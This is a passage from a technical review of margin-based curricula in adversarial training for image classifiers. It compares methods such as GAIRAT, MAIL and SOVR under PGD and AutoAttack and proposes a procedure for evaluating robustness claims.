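| Confidence limit | CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet-20 | 83.99% (80.67%) | 44.54% (45.19%) |
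| Confidence limit | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 86.84% (86.18%) | 50.75% (49.72%) |
| Confidence limit | CIFAR-100 | PreAct-ResNet-20 | 57.90% (51.76%) | 22.93% (21.93%) |
| Confidence limit | CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 62.95% (60.77%) | 24.56% (24.54%) |

At the usual budget, starting with easy attacks raised clean accuracy in every case, by 0.7 to 6.1 points, and changed robust accuracy by at most about one point in either direction.

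The benefit can be much larger when the budget is large, because full-strength attacks from the start can prevent a network from learning anything useful. On MNIST with a budget of 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1, plain AT produced a network that gave the same output for every image, with 11.22% accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues tried other optimisers, learning rates and random seeds, but could not get plain AT to work at any budget of 0.35 or above. With the confidence limit, the network reached 97.87% accuracy on clean images and 58.50% under AutoAttack.

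Sitawarin and colleagues attribute their gains to a smoother loss, one whose gradient changes less abruptly as the parameters change. They measured a smoother loss late in training, which they expected to reduce overfitting. But the gap between training and test robustness on CIFAR-10 was 2.33 points with the confidence limit and 2.42 with plain AT, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Combining the two directions

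Training can both favour small margins and start with weak attacks, because the first sets the priority of each image and the second sets the strength of its attack. The simplest way to combine them would be to run them in sequence. The confidence limit reaches full PGD at epoch 70 in the schedule above, and MAIL starts reweighting at epoch 75, so training with the confidence limit could serve as the burn-in for MAIL.

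Running them at the same time causes a problem for scores taken at the end of the attack. Suppose full PGD would bring two images to probability margins of −0.4 and −0.9. MAIL-AT's settings would give the second image 3.7 times the weight of the first. If a confidence limit of 0.3 stops both attacks at a margin of about −0.3, the two images get almost the same weight, even though the second is much more vulnerable. The clean margin avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the attack. GAIRAT's step count also avoids it, because the count is complete when the attack first succeeds.

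Such a combination would give vulnerable images more weight but train on milder versions of them. That might reduce the risk that favouring the lowest margins concentrates training on examples far past the boundary. It would not help with mislabelled images, because even a mild attack leaves them with the wrong label and a high priority.

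## How to test whether a margin curriculum improved robustness

The first evidence for margin-based curricula came mostly from tests with PGD, the attack used in training. Under stronger attacks, several of the gains disappeared and some became losses, with GAIRAT the clearest case.

### GAIRAT's gain under PGD

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* compares GAIRAT with plain AT on CIFAR-10, using the large network WRN-32-10. The table gives medians of five runs. "Last" is the network at the end of training, and "best" is the most robust one saved during training. PGD+ takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points, and an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly throughout the attack.

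| Method | Checkpoint | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | Last | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
| GAIRAT | Last | 85.49% | 53.76% | 50.32% |
| Plain AT | Best | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| GAIRAT | Best | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |

At the last checkpoint, GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 7.0 percentage points higher than plain AT's, and its clean accuracy was 1.1 points lower. At the best checkpoint, the gain under PGD was 5.9 points. Plain AT's own PGD accuracy differed by 5.2 points between the two checkpoints, almost as much as the gain from the curriculum. Comparing GAIRAT's best checkpoint with plain AT's last one would therefore give a gain of 11 points.

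The PGD+ results were already a warning sign, because at the last checkpoint the extra steps and restarts lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by 3.4 points and plain AT's by only 0.7. The paper concedes that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against all attacks, but argues that a defence trained on one attack cannot be expected to stop every other. This argument is weak because all these attacks search the same set of permitted perturbations, so an error found by any of them shows that the network is not robust on that image.

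### Rescaling the logits inside the attack

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found a simple attack that exposes the problem. They first retrained GAIRAT on the CIFAR-10 training images alone, because the published network had also trained on extra images. They then ran PGD with the logits multiplied by a positive constant $\alpha$ before softmax. This scaling never changes which logit is largest, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

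Rescaling with $\alpha = 10$ lowered GAIRAT's accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89% under 20-step PGD and from 50.32% to 43.27% under PGD+. The same rescaling weakened the 20-step attack against a public plain AT network, which scored 52.61% under it, and a network from friendly adversarial training, which scored 68.63%. Hitaj and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100 and found that ordinary PGD, with $\alpha = 1$, was the strongest attack against both of these networks.

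A fair comparison uses each method's lowest accuracy under attack. With 20-step PGD, that is 43.89% for GAIRAT and 46.73% for plain AT, so GAIRAT is about 3 points worse. Using only the rescaled attack would make it look 9 points worse. The comparison is still rough because the 46.73% comes from the GAIRAT paper and may have been measured on a different network from the public one.

The effect of $\alpha$ can be read off the gradient of the cross-entropy. If $p_k^{(\alpha)}$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ after the rescaling, the gradient with respect to the image is

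$$\nabla_x L = \alpha \sum_{k \ne y} p_k^{(\alpha)}\left(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\right).$$

Each term of the sum points in the direction that raises one wrong class relative to the true class, weighted by the wrong class's probability. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the factor $\alpha$ in front has no effect. The value of $\alpha$ affects the PGD step only by redistributing the weight among the wrong classes.

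Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a logit of 1.0, the runner-up 0.8 and each of the other eight classes 0. Without rescaling, the runner-up gets only 22% of the weight on the wrong classes. The other 78% goes to eight classes that are unlikely to overtake the true one, and their directions may partly cancel. Rescaling with $\alpha = 10$ raises the runner-up's share to 99.7%, so the attack concentrates on the class closest to overtaking the true one.

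The same rescaling weakens the attack on a confident network. If the logit margin is 12, multiplying by 10 makes it 120, and the gradient rounds to zero, as it did in the network with very large logits that Croce and Hein studied. This probably explains why the other two networks looked more robust under the rescaled attack.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger gradients that get past the defence, citing Croce and Hein's experiment. That explanation fits GAIRAT poorly, because dividing the logits helped the attack in that experiment, whereas attacking GAIRAT requires multiplying them, which suggests that GAIRAT's logits are too close together.

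It also explains why longer attacks revealed so little. Hitaj and colleagues report that even 200 very small PGD steps hardly reduced GAIRAT's accuracy. Extra steps can bring an attack closer to the maximum of its loss, but the point with the highest cross-entropy within the budget need not be the one with the lowest margin, as the three-class example in the section on estimating margins showed.

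### MAIL under several attacks

Wang and colleagues tested GAIRAT and their own method, MAIL, under attacks that can separate the two influences. Auto-PGD keeps the cross-entropy but adapts the step size, and the Carlini–Wagner attack uses the logit margin. The results are averages of five runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the PGD attack uses 100 steps.

| Method | Clean | PGD | Auto-PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
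|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 84.86% | 48.91% | 47.70% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 50.95% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 53.20% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
| MART | 82.28% | 53.50% | 52.73% | 51.59% | 48.40% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.37% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.92% | 52.89% | 50.60% |

Better step sizes lowered GAIRAT's score by 3.9 points and a different loss lowered it by 15.0, so the choice of loss mattered more. For plain AT, the Carlini–Wagner attack was weaker than PGD. GAIRAT scored 6 points higher than plain AT under PGD but 12 points lower under Carlini–Wagner, so the ranking depends on which attack a paper reports.

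MAIL-AT is more robust than GAIRAT under AutoAttack, but its gain of 6.3 points under PGD still becomes a loss of 0.7 points. On WRN-32-10, plain AT scored 48.46% under AutoAttack, MAIL-AT 47.10% and GAIRAT 40.30%.

MAIL-TRADES is the best result for a margin weight in these tables. Under AutoAttack, it beat TRADES by 2.5 points on the ResNet-18 and by 0.5 on the larger network (53.90% against 53.40%). The smaller gap is about 2.6 standard errors, given the variation between runs, so it is probably more than chance. But its clean accuracy was lower than that of TRADES, by 2.2 points on the smaller network and 2.4 on the larger. A comparison with a single TRADES run can't show whether the margin weights achieved anything that a larger $\beta$ would not.

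### A wider comparison under AutoAttack

Kanai and colleagues retrained networks with GAIRAT, MAIL, max-margin training, MART and entropy-weighted training. MART weights a TRADES-like penalty by the network's lack of confidence on the clean image. Entropy-weighted training gives more weight to images with high-entropy predictions. The scores are AutoAttack accuracies, averaged over three runs. The network is a PreActResNet-18 except in the second column. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

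| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| MART | 46.9% | 50.4% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| Max-margin | 37.2% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 18.4% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| Entropy weighting | 48.2% | 51.6% | 47.6% | 23.5% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 23.2% |

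On CIFAR-10, no method in the first group clearly beat plain AT, and three of them were 8 to 11 points worse on both networks. SVHN is the exception, with gains of 2.0 points for entropy weighting and 1.3 for MART, although TRADES gained more than either. On CIFAR-100, MART's lead of 0.2 points is within the variation between runs.

Entropy weighting and MART, which held up, both keep training on easy images. Entropy weighting adds its variable weight to a constant weight of 1, and MART applies an unweighted adversarial loss to every image. GAIRAT and MAIL can reduce the weight of an easy image almost to zero, and both did badly on all three datasets. This comparison is only suggestive because the methods differ in other ways too, but it is consistent with the good results of MAIL-TRADES, whose weights vary mildly.

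The ranking also depends somewhat on the attack budget. Kanai and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 12/255, which is larger than the one used in training. MART then scored 29.6% and plain AT scored 28.6%. GAIRAT scored 19%, no better than before.

Kanai and colleagues also ran individual attacks. SPSA is an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs and never computes it directly. These are the results for the smaller network on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps for each of the first three attacks:

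| Method | PGD | PGD on the logit margin | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 52.5% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| GAIRAT | 62.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 55.0% | 42.1% | 49.1% | 39.6% |
| Max-margin | 51.6% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 37.2% |

An attack that estimates the gradient, such as SPSA, should find fewer errors than one that computes it, such as PGD. This holds for plain AT, but against GAIRAT, SPSA found far more errors than PGD did, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. Kanai and colleagues' gradient measurements are consistent with this. GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest cross-entropy gradients of all the methods, even though some of their logits still changed quickly with the input. The loss used by PGD therefore changed little under perturbations to which the network was sensitive.

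The weakness of max-margin training, by contrast, showed up only under AutoAttack, which lowered its score by another 14 points. It scored about as well as plain adversarial training under SPSA and under PGD with either loss, so changing the loss or using a gradient-free attack would not have been enough to catch the problem.

### Disagreements between the two studies

Wang et al. and Kanai et al. agree on the direction of the results but not on their size. MAIL-AT was 0.7 points behind plain AT on ResNet-18 in the first study and 8.4 points behind on a similar network in the second. Part of the gap comes from the baseline, since plain AT scored 44.90% in one study and 48.0% in the other. That 3-point difference is unrelated to margins and is larger than MAIL-TRADES's gain over TRADES.

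The settings for MAIL may also have differed. Wang and colleagues give the offset in MAIL-AT's weight as −0.5, while Kanai and colleagues give 0.5. They used the published code, so this may only be a different sign convention. If it isn't, Kanai and colleagues tested a weight that begins to fall at a much higher margin than the original.

Their rule for choosing a checkpoint is a more definite problem. They kept the network with the highest accuracy on test images under PGD. If a training method can make PGD miss adversarial examples, this rule tends to select the checkpoint where PGD is weakest, which need not be the most robust one. GAIRAT's unusually high PGD score of 62.0% is what one would expect from this rule. GAIRAT might have scored higher on AutoAttack at another checkpoint, but it is unlikely to have gained the 10 points it needed to match plain AT.

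### Where the margins went

To find out why the methods failed, Kanai and colleagues attacked every CIFAR-10 training image and plotted a histogram of the resulting logit margins. Plain AT produced two peaks, one for easy images with large positive margins and one for hard images with margins around zero. GAIRAT, MAIL and the other methods that emphasise hard images produced a single, sharper peak near zero.

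They conclude that weighting lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the hard ones. At the end of training, the average margin was 3.66 for plain AT, 0.26 for GAIRAT and 0.03 for MAIL. On the larger network, the averages were 6.96, 0.72 and 0.20.

The weight functions are a plausible explanation. GAIRAT and MAIL-AT give almost no weight to images that survive the training attack, so training stops increasing an image's margin soon after the image becomes safe against that attack, and margins collect just above zero. A slightly better attack can then reverse many predictions at once. Plain AT keeps increasing the margins of such images slightly, so they end up further above zero.

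The histograms are limited as evidence because they describe training images. An overfitted network can have large margins on those and small ones on new images, and the averages come from the end of a 200-epoch run, when plain AT overfits badly. The histograms also don't track individual images, so they can't prove that the images that are easy for one network are the ones that lost their margin in another.

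Rescaling the logits also complicates the test, because it changes the margins but not the predictions. Kanai and colleagues partly deal with this by also counting potentially misclassified images. Rescaling doesn't change this count, because it affects the margins and the logit gradients equally. On test images, most of the methods had a larger share of potentially misclassified images than plain AT, and the methods with large shares also had low accuracy under AutoAttack. These results support the diagnosis better than the histograms do.

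The average margin does not reliably predict robust accuracy either. On CIFAR-10, it was 2.25 with entropy weighting and 3.66 with plain AT, even though the two methods were equally robust. But on SVHN, the averages were 9.32 for entropy weighting, 8.08 for MART and 7.55 for plain AT, which is the same order as their AutoAttack scores.

### Later tests of reweighting

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, derive the weights from an optimisation problem instead of choosing a formula by hand. In their method, DONE, an imaginary opponent picks the perturbations and also the weights, with the aim of making the total loss as high as possible. A penalty of strength $r$ keeps the weights from straying too far from equality. The opponent's best choice has a simple form:

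$$w_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{\ell_i}{r}\right) = p_{y_i}(x_i+\delta_i)^{-1/r}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the adversarial cross-entropy. A large $r$ gives nearly equal weights, and as $r$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the example with the highest loss. With $r = 1$, an image whose true class has a probability of 0.1 gets nine times the weight of an image whose true class has a probability of 0.9.

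On CIFAR-10, three versions of DONE, which differ in how the training attack takes its steps, raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from plain AT's 49.29% to between 57.65% and 58.71%. Under AutoAttack, the gain again nearly disappeared, with the three versions scoring 44.20% to 45.58% and plain AT scoring 45.22%. The margin-weighted training of Zeng and colleagues, which Sow and colleagues included as a baseline, scored only 40.9%.

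Two of the versions have better AutoAttack results on other datasets. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Plain AT | GAIRAT | MAIL | DONE-PGD | DONE-ADAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 46.27% | 39.41% | 41.38% | 48.32% | 49.13% |
| STL-10 | 32.58% | 30.42% | 32.86% | 33.71% | 34.59% |
| GTSRB | 57.83% | 51.18% | 53.44% | 57.25% | 57.70% |

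SVHN is again the dataset where reweighting helps, though GAIRAT and MAIL still lose there. Overfitting may be one reason. In the GAIRAT paper's experiments, plain AT on SVHN lost robust accuracy and some clean test accuracy as training went on, so a method that reduces overfitting has more to gain on this dataset.

These tables don't report variation between runs, so gains of 1 or 2 points are hard to judge. In the CIFAR-10 baselines, the clean and PGD scores for GAIRAT (83.22% and 54.81%) are identical to those of Wang and colleagues, even though they used a longer attack, but the AutoAttack score is 41.10% instead of 33.35%. The three scores may not all come from the same network.

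Sow and colleagues also wanted to protect the weakest classes. The three most vulnerable CIFAR-10 classes had an average accuracy of 28.35% with plain AT and about 40% with DONE. This improvement would be valuable against an attacker who chooses which images to attack. But it was measured only with PGD, which overstated DONE's overall improvement by about 8 points, so the benefit for the weak classes is unproven.

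Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, tested MAIL again as a baseline for a new loss term. Over three runs with WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, MAIL scored 60.49% under 20-step PGD and plain AT scored 56.32%, but under AutoAttack MAIL scored 47.11% and plain AT 51.92%. SPSA again reversed the PGD ranking, with MAIL at 59.25%, lower than its PGD score, and plain AT at 61.05%, higher than its PGD score. On Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the AutoAttack scores were 17.42% for MAIL, 17.91% for plain AT and 19.18% for MART.

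Across the four studies that used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT scored 4 to 12 points below plain AT, and MAIL with a cross-entropy loss scored about 1 to 9 points below it. Kanai and colleagues re-tested only this version of MAIL, and the scores in the two later studies appear to be for the same version. Most of the evidence for the more promising MAIL-TRADES therefore still comes from its inventors.

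### A test procedure

Each of these studies omits something that would have made its result easier to trust. A test that includes these missing parts has seven steps.

1. Tune the baselines as thoroughly as the new method. Plain AT and TRADES need the same number of trial settings, including learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Kanai and colleagues searched a grid of settings for their own loss but took the settings of GAIRAT and MAIL from published code, and Fakorede and colleagues likewise kept the original settings of their baselines. For TRADES, the search should cover several values of $\beta$, so that the comparison can be made at equal clean accuracy. This step exposes gains that come from a weak baseline or from a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

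2. Fix one rule for choosing the checkpoint and apply it to every method. The rule should use images held out from both training and testing, and an attack on the logit margin instead of the cross-entropy. Otherwise a method can win by early stopping alone, which was worth 5 points to plain AT in the GAIRAT experiments, or the rule can favour the networks that fool PGD best.

3. Add a random control that takes the same amount of computation. For a selection method, the control attacks an equal number of randomly chosen images. For a weighting method, it can calculate the usual weights and then shuffle them among the images in the batch. The shuffled weights are just as uneven, but they have no connection with the margins. If the control does equally well, the benefit came from noisier updates or less overfitting, and the margins contributed nothing. A method that adds computation also needs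 a plain AT baseline that runs for as long.

4. Repeat every run with several random seeds. In the comparison by Kanai and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was often around 0.3 points. With three runs per method, a difference then has to reach about 0.7 points before it passes the usual 5% test of significance, and with five runs about 0.4. Many of the published gains under AutoAttack are close to these sizes, so a single run can't distinguish them from luck.

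5. Report clean accuracy and AutoAttack on the whole test set. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the sampling error of a single score is about 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 for a sample of 1,000. AutoAttack exposes networks that resist only one loss or one step size. The max-margin results show why the full set of attacks is necessary.

6. Attack the method's own weak point. AutoAttack has fixed settings, and its score is still only an upper bound. For a curriculum that leaves margins small, a suitable attack runs PGD on the logit margin against each wrong class in turn, from many starting points, and tries several values of $\alpha$ with the cross-entropy. The score to report is the share of images that survive everything, AutoAttack included. It is also worth running SPSA next to PGD. If SPSA finds more errors, the gradients are misleading and the true accuracy may be lower still.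 In Kanai and colleagues' tests AutoAttack was always the strongest single attack, but a new method could fail in a new way.

7. Plot the margins on test images. For each image, the margin should be the lowest that any of the attacks reached, since PGD alone overstates the margins of just those networks that are in doubt. Dividing by a measure of how fast the logits change makes two networks comparable. Plotting each image's margin under the new method against its margin under plain AT also shows which images moved. A curriculum that works as intended should move images from just below zero to above it without pulling many others down. If accuracy rises while the easy images slide towards zero, the gain may vanish under a slightly larger budget or a better attack.

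## Losses that widen the margin of hard examples

Kanai and colleagues conclude from their margin histograms that weighting the cross-entropy, as GAIRAT and MAIL do, is a poor way to emphasise hard examples. They instead keep cross-entropy for the easy examples and use another loss for the hard ones. Other methods change the loss on misclassified images, give each image its own attack budget, or train on the distance to the decision boundary.

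### Switching to a one-vs-the-rest loss

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. The one-vs-the-rest loss (OVR) instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem and adds up the $K$ results:

$$L_{\mathrm{OVR}} = \log\left(1+e^{-z_y}\right) + \sum_{k \ne y} \log\left(1+e^{z_k}\right)$$

The OVR loss approaches zero only when the true class's logit is far above zero and every other logit is far below zero. After the short attack on the cat photograph used earlier, the logits were 2.0 for cat, 1.8 for dog and −0.5 for ship. These logits give a cross-entropy of 0.64 and an OVR loss of 2.55, of which the dog logit contributes 1.95. Kanai and colleagues prove that the OVR loss is never smaller than cross-entropy.

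They decided against using the logit margin itself as the loss, because it involves only the strongest wrong class.

Their method, SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest), handles each batch in three steps:

1. It attacks every image with ordinary ten-step PGD on the cross-entropy.
2. It sorts the results by logit margin and puts the lowest $M$ per cent in a set $\mathbb{L}$ and the rest in a set $\mathbb{S}$.
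3. It updates the network on

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in \mathbb{S}} L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x_i+\delta_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathbb{L}} L_{\mathrm{OVR}}(x_i+\delta_i, y_i)\right].$$

For CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, $M$ is 40 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, so about 51 images in a batch of 128 get the OVR loss. The method needs no extra attacks, and the sorting takes negligible time.

### The factor of two

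Kanai and colleagues justify OVR with a simplified model in which training adjusts the logits of a single image directly, starting from zero. If the loss has weight $w$, then after a long time $t$ the logit margins are approximately

$$g_{\mathrm{CE}} \approx \log(Kwt), \qquad g_{\mathrm{OVR}} \approx 2\log(wt).$$

The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks in proportion to $e^{-g}$, where $g$ is the margin. Under OVR, the gradient on each logit depends only on that logit, which supplies half the margin, so it shrinks more slowly, as $e^{-g/2}$. A larger weight just adds a constant to the margin, because the weight is inside the logarithm. For any fixed weights, the OVR margin therefore tends to twice the cross-entropy margin.

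But the limit is still far off at $t = 1000$. With ten classes and both weights at 1, the exact solutions give margins of 9.2 for cross-entropy and 13.8 for OVR, a ratio of 1.5. Raising the cross-entropy weight to 5 increases its margin to only 10.8, and cross-entropy would need a weight of about 99 to match OVR's margin.

Results on real networks were fairly close to the prediction. When Kanai and colleagues used OVR on every example, the average margin at the end of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was 1.87 times the average with cross-entropy. The ratio was 1.78 with a larger network, 1.76 on SVHN and 1.56 on CIFAR-100.

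The theorem doesn't fully explain SOVR, because it describes large margins and SOVR applies the loss to the smallest ones. When the true class and its strongest rival have equal logits, cross-entropy and OVR push those two logits apart at the same rate. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a selected example on the boundary therefore gets only 40% of the push it would get in plain AT. But OVR pushes down the logits of the other wrong classes much harder. For the attacked cat photograph, OVR's gradient on the ship logit is 0.15 even after multiplying by 0.4, compared with 0.04 for cross-entropy. This may explain part of SOVR's benefit, since SOVR did especially well against the parts of AutoAttack that target each wrong class in turn.

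### SOVR under AutoAttack

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets, averaged over three runs. When SOVR is combined with TRADES, it replaces the cross-entropy on clean images and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. The last two rows add techniques from other work. Weight perturbation alters the network's parameters as well as the images during training to raise the loss. The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

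| Setting | Plain AT | TRADES | SOVR | SOVR with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 48.0% (81.6%) | 48.8% (82.5%) | 49.4% (81.9%) | 49.8% (81.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.9% (85.6%) | 52.9% (84.2%) | 53.1% (85.0%) | 53.3% (83.1%) |
| SVHN | 45.6% (89.8%) | 49.4% (88.7%) | 48.5% (90.0%) | 49.9% (88.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.7% (53.0%) | 23.2% (53.8%) | 24.3% (52.1%) | 24.6% (51.6%) |
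| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, weight perturbation | 55.0% (87.8%) | 55.6% (84.9%) | 56.0% (86.9%) | 56.4% (84.9%) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, one million synthetic images | 59.3% (88.5%) | 60.1% (86.1%) | 60.9% (88.1%) | 60.9% (86.1%) |

SOVR had higher robust accuracy than plain AT in every row, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and lost at most 0.9 points of clean accuracy. The gain with synthetic images is less certain than the others because the plain AT runs there varied by 0.9 points. Compared with TRADES, SOVR was about equally robust on CIFAR-10 without the added techniques, less robust on SVHN and more robust on CIFAR-100. Adding SOVR to TRADES raised robust accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by up to 2.2 points in the first four rows. A larger $\beta$ in TRADES might have had a similar effect.

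SOVR's attack results are the reverse of GAIRAT's. On CIFAR-10, SOVR had lower robust accuracy than plain AT under 100-step PGD (50.9% against 52.5%) but higher robust accuracy under PGD on the logit margin (51.5% against 50.0%). Testing with ordinary PGD alone would have missed this improvement.

Wider margins explain SOVR's gain over plain AT better on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN. The average margin on the CIFAR-10 training images rose from 3.66 with plain AT to 4.34 with SOVR. This increase doesn't seem to come merely from rescaling the logits, because their gradients hardly changed and fewer images were potentially misclassified. On SVHN, the average margin rose only from 7.55 to 7.59, even though SOVR's advantage over plain AT was largest there.

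### Using the loss on every example

Kanai and colleagues varied the share of CIFAR-10 examples trained with OVR, holding $\lambda$ at 0.4 and raising $M$ from 0 (plain AT) to 100 (OVR on all examples). Training margins grew steadily with $M$, but so did the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, and accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at $M = 40$. They argue that OVR keeps widening the margins of examples that already have large ones, and that the network overfits to those examples.

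This is the clearest evidence so far that selection itself helps. In the comparisons of GAIRAT and MAIL with plain AT, any harm could come from the extreme weights. Here the loss, the attack and $\lambda$ stay the same, and only the share of examples changes. But the experiment doesn't include a run with OVR on a random 40% of each batch, so the optimum at 40 could mean that a moderate amount of OVR is best, whichever examples get it. Raising $\lambda$ with $M$ held at 40 had much the same effect, with wider margins and a larger gap.

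The tuned settings also suggest that selection matters less when something else limits overfitting. For SOVR with TRADES, Kanai and colleagues set $M$ to 100, which means no selection, both with weight perturbation and with synthetic images. They kept $M$ at 40 for SOVR without TRADES in both cases.

### MART and misclassified images

MART also changes the loss, but according to how the network classifies the clean image. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, a different team from the one behind MAIL, began with an experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network with plain AT and collected the 13% of training images that it misclassified without an attack, plus an equal number that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, treating one of the two groups differently each time, and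 measured accuracy under 20-step PGD:

- Leaving the misclassified images unattacked reduced robustness drastically. Leaving the correctly classified group unattacked reduced it only slightly.
- Attacking the misclassified images with single-step FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference. For the correctly classified group, the weaker attack did some harm.
- Adding a KL penalty like the one in TRADES helped in both cases, but much more on the misclassified images.

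Misclassified images needed an attack, but not a strong one, and the choice of loss mattered more. This is evidence against using extra attack steps on the lowest-margin examples, though it comes from one small network evaluated with PGD.

The MART loss for one image is

$$-\log p_y(x+\delta) - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x+\delta)\right) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\right)\left(1-p_y(x)\right).$$

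The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class, so it penalises a small margin. With two classes, the two terms are equal, so their sum is twice the cross-entropy. With more classes, the second term specifically penalises the strongest wrong class. For the attacked cat photograph, the two terms are 0.64 and 0.56.

The final factor, $1-p_y(x)$, gives the KL penalty more weight on images where the clean prediction assigns the true class a low probability. It replaces a hard split between correctly and incorrectly classified images, which training could not optimise directly. The other two terms apply to every image with full weight, which may be why MART's accuracy under AutoAttack stayed close to that of plain AT.

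### A separate budget for each image

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, question the fixed budget. Their max-margin adversarial training tries to increase each image's distance $d_i$ to the decision boundary until it reaches a threshold $d_{\max}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \max(0,\, d_{\max} - d_i) + \beta \sum_{j\ \text{misclassified}} L(x_j, y_j)$$

Lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point provably increases the image's distance to the decision boundary, so training only needs to find that point. For each correctly classified image, the method runs PGD with the perturbation size stored the last time the image was used. It then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes and stores the new size. If this size is below $d_{\max}$, the network trains on the boundary point with cross-entropy. The method does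 not attack misclassified images. The full loss also includes cross-entropy on clean images, because without it the loss varied so little around each image that the boundary was hard to find with PGD.

Ding and colleagues also explain that when a fixed budget is smaller than an image's distance from the boundary, an update that lowers the worst-case logit margin loss raises a lower bound on that distance. When the budget is larger, the update raises only an upper bound. For an image 3 colour levels from the boundary, plain AT with a budget of 8 can therefore reduce the loss at 8 levels while the boundary stays where it is or moves closer.

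In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 training images with an $\ell_2$ budget, 37.8% of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary at the end of plain AT, compared with 20.4% for max-margin training. Plain AT also increased the margins of some easy images beyond its training budget of 2.5.

The method seemed to work in tests with many PGD attacks, including some made against other networks. With a threshold of 32/255, it scored 47.18% at the usual budget of 8/255 and 18.91% at 16/255, while plain AT scored 46.47% and 12.33%. Ding and colleagues also checked for gradient masking with SPSA on 100 images and found none. Later tests with AutoAttack ranked plain AT above the method.

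Max-margin training is only loosely a margin-based curriculum. It drops images beyond the threshold from the adversarial loss, but it gives an image 1 level from the boundary no explicit priority over one 10 levels away.

### Moving the boundary directly

Xu and colleagues, who found that plain AT moves the boundary towards some vulnerable images, add that missing priority. Their method, DyART, minimises cross-entropy on clean images plus a cost that falls with the distance $R$:

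$$h(R) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha R} & \text{if } R < r_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To train on this cost, they derive its gradient with respect to the network's parameters. If $\hat{x}$ is the nearest boundary point and $g$ the logit margin, then under the maximum norm

$$\nabla_\theta h(R) = \frac{h'(R)}{\|\nabla_x g(\hat{x})\|_1}\,\nabla_\theta g(\hat{x}).$$

Raising the margin at $\hat{x}$ moves the boundary away from the image. The denominator converts the change in logits into a distance. If the margin falls by 20 per unit of input change, raising it by 0.1 moves the boundary by 0.005, or about 1.3 colour levels. Max-margin training omits this conversion.

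Finding $\hat{x}$ with the FAB attack requires a gradient for every class. Xu and colleagues avoid this by replacing the largest wrong logit with a smooth maximum over all the wrong logits. The resulting boundary is always slightly closer to the image than the real one, so the method underestimates the distance. Images on the wrong side of the smoothed boundary contribute only their clean loss, so the method starts with ten epochs of ordinary training.

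The exponential weighting is almost flat at the published settings. With $\alpha = 3$ and $r_0 = 16/255$, an image on the boundary gets 1.2 times the weight of one 16 levels away. The cut-off at $r_0$ and the conversion factor probably affect the priorities more. The method reduced the conflict between images in a single update. On a network without prior adversarial training, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the images within 4 levels of it, compared with 29.2% under plain AT.

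These are the AutoAttack results with WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 85.65% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
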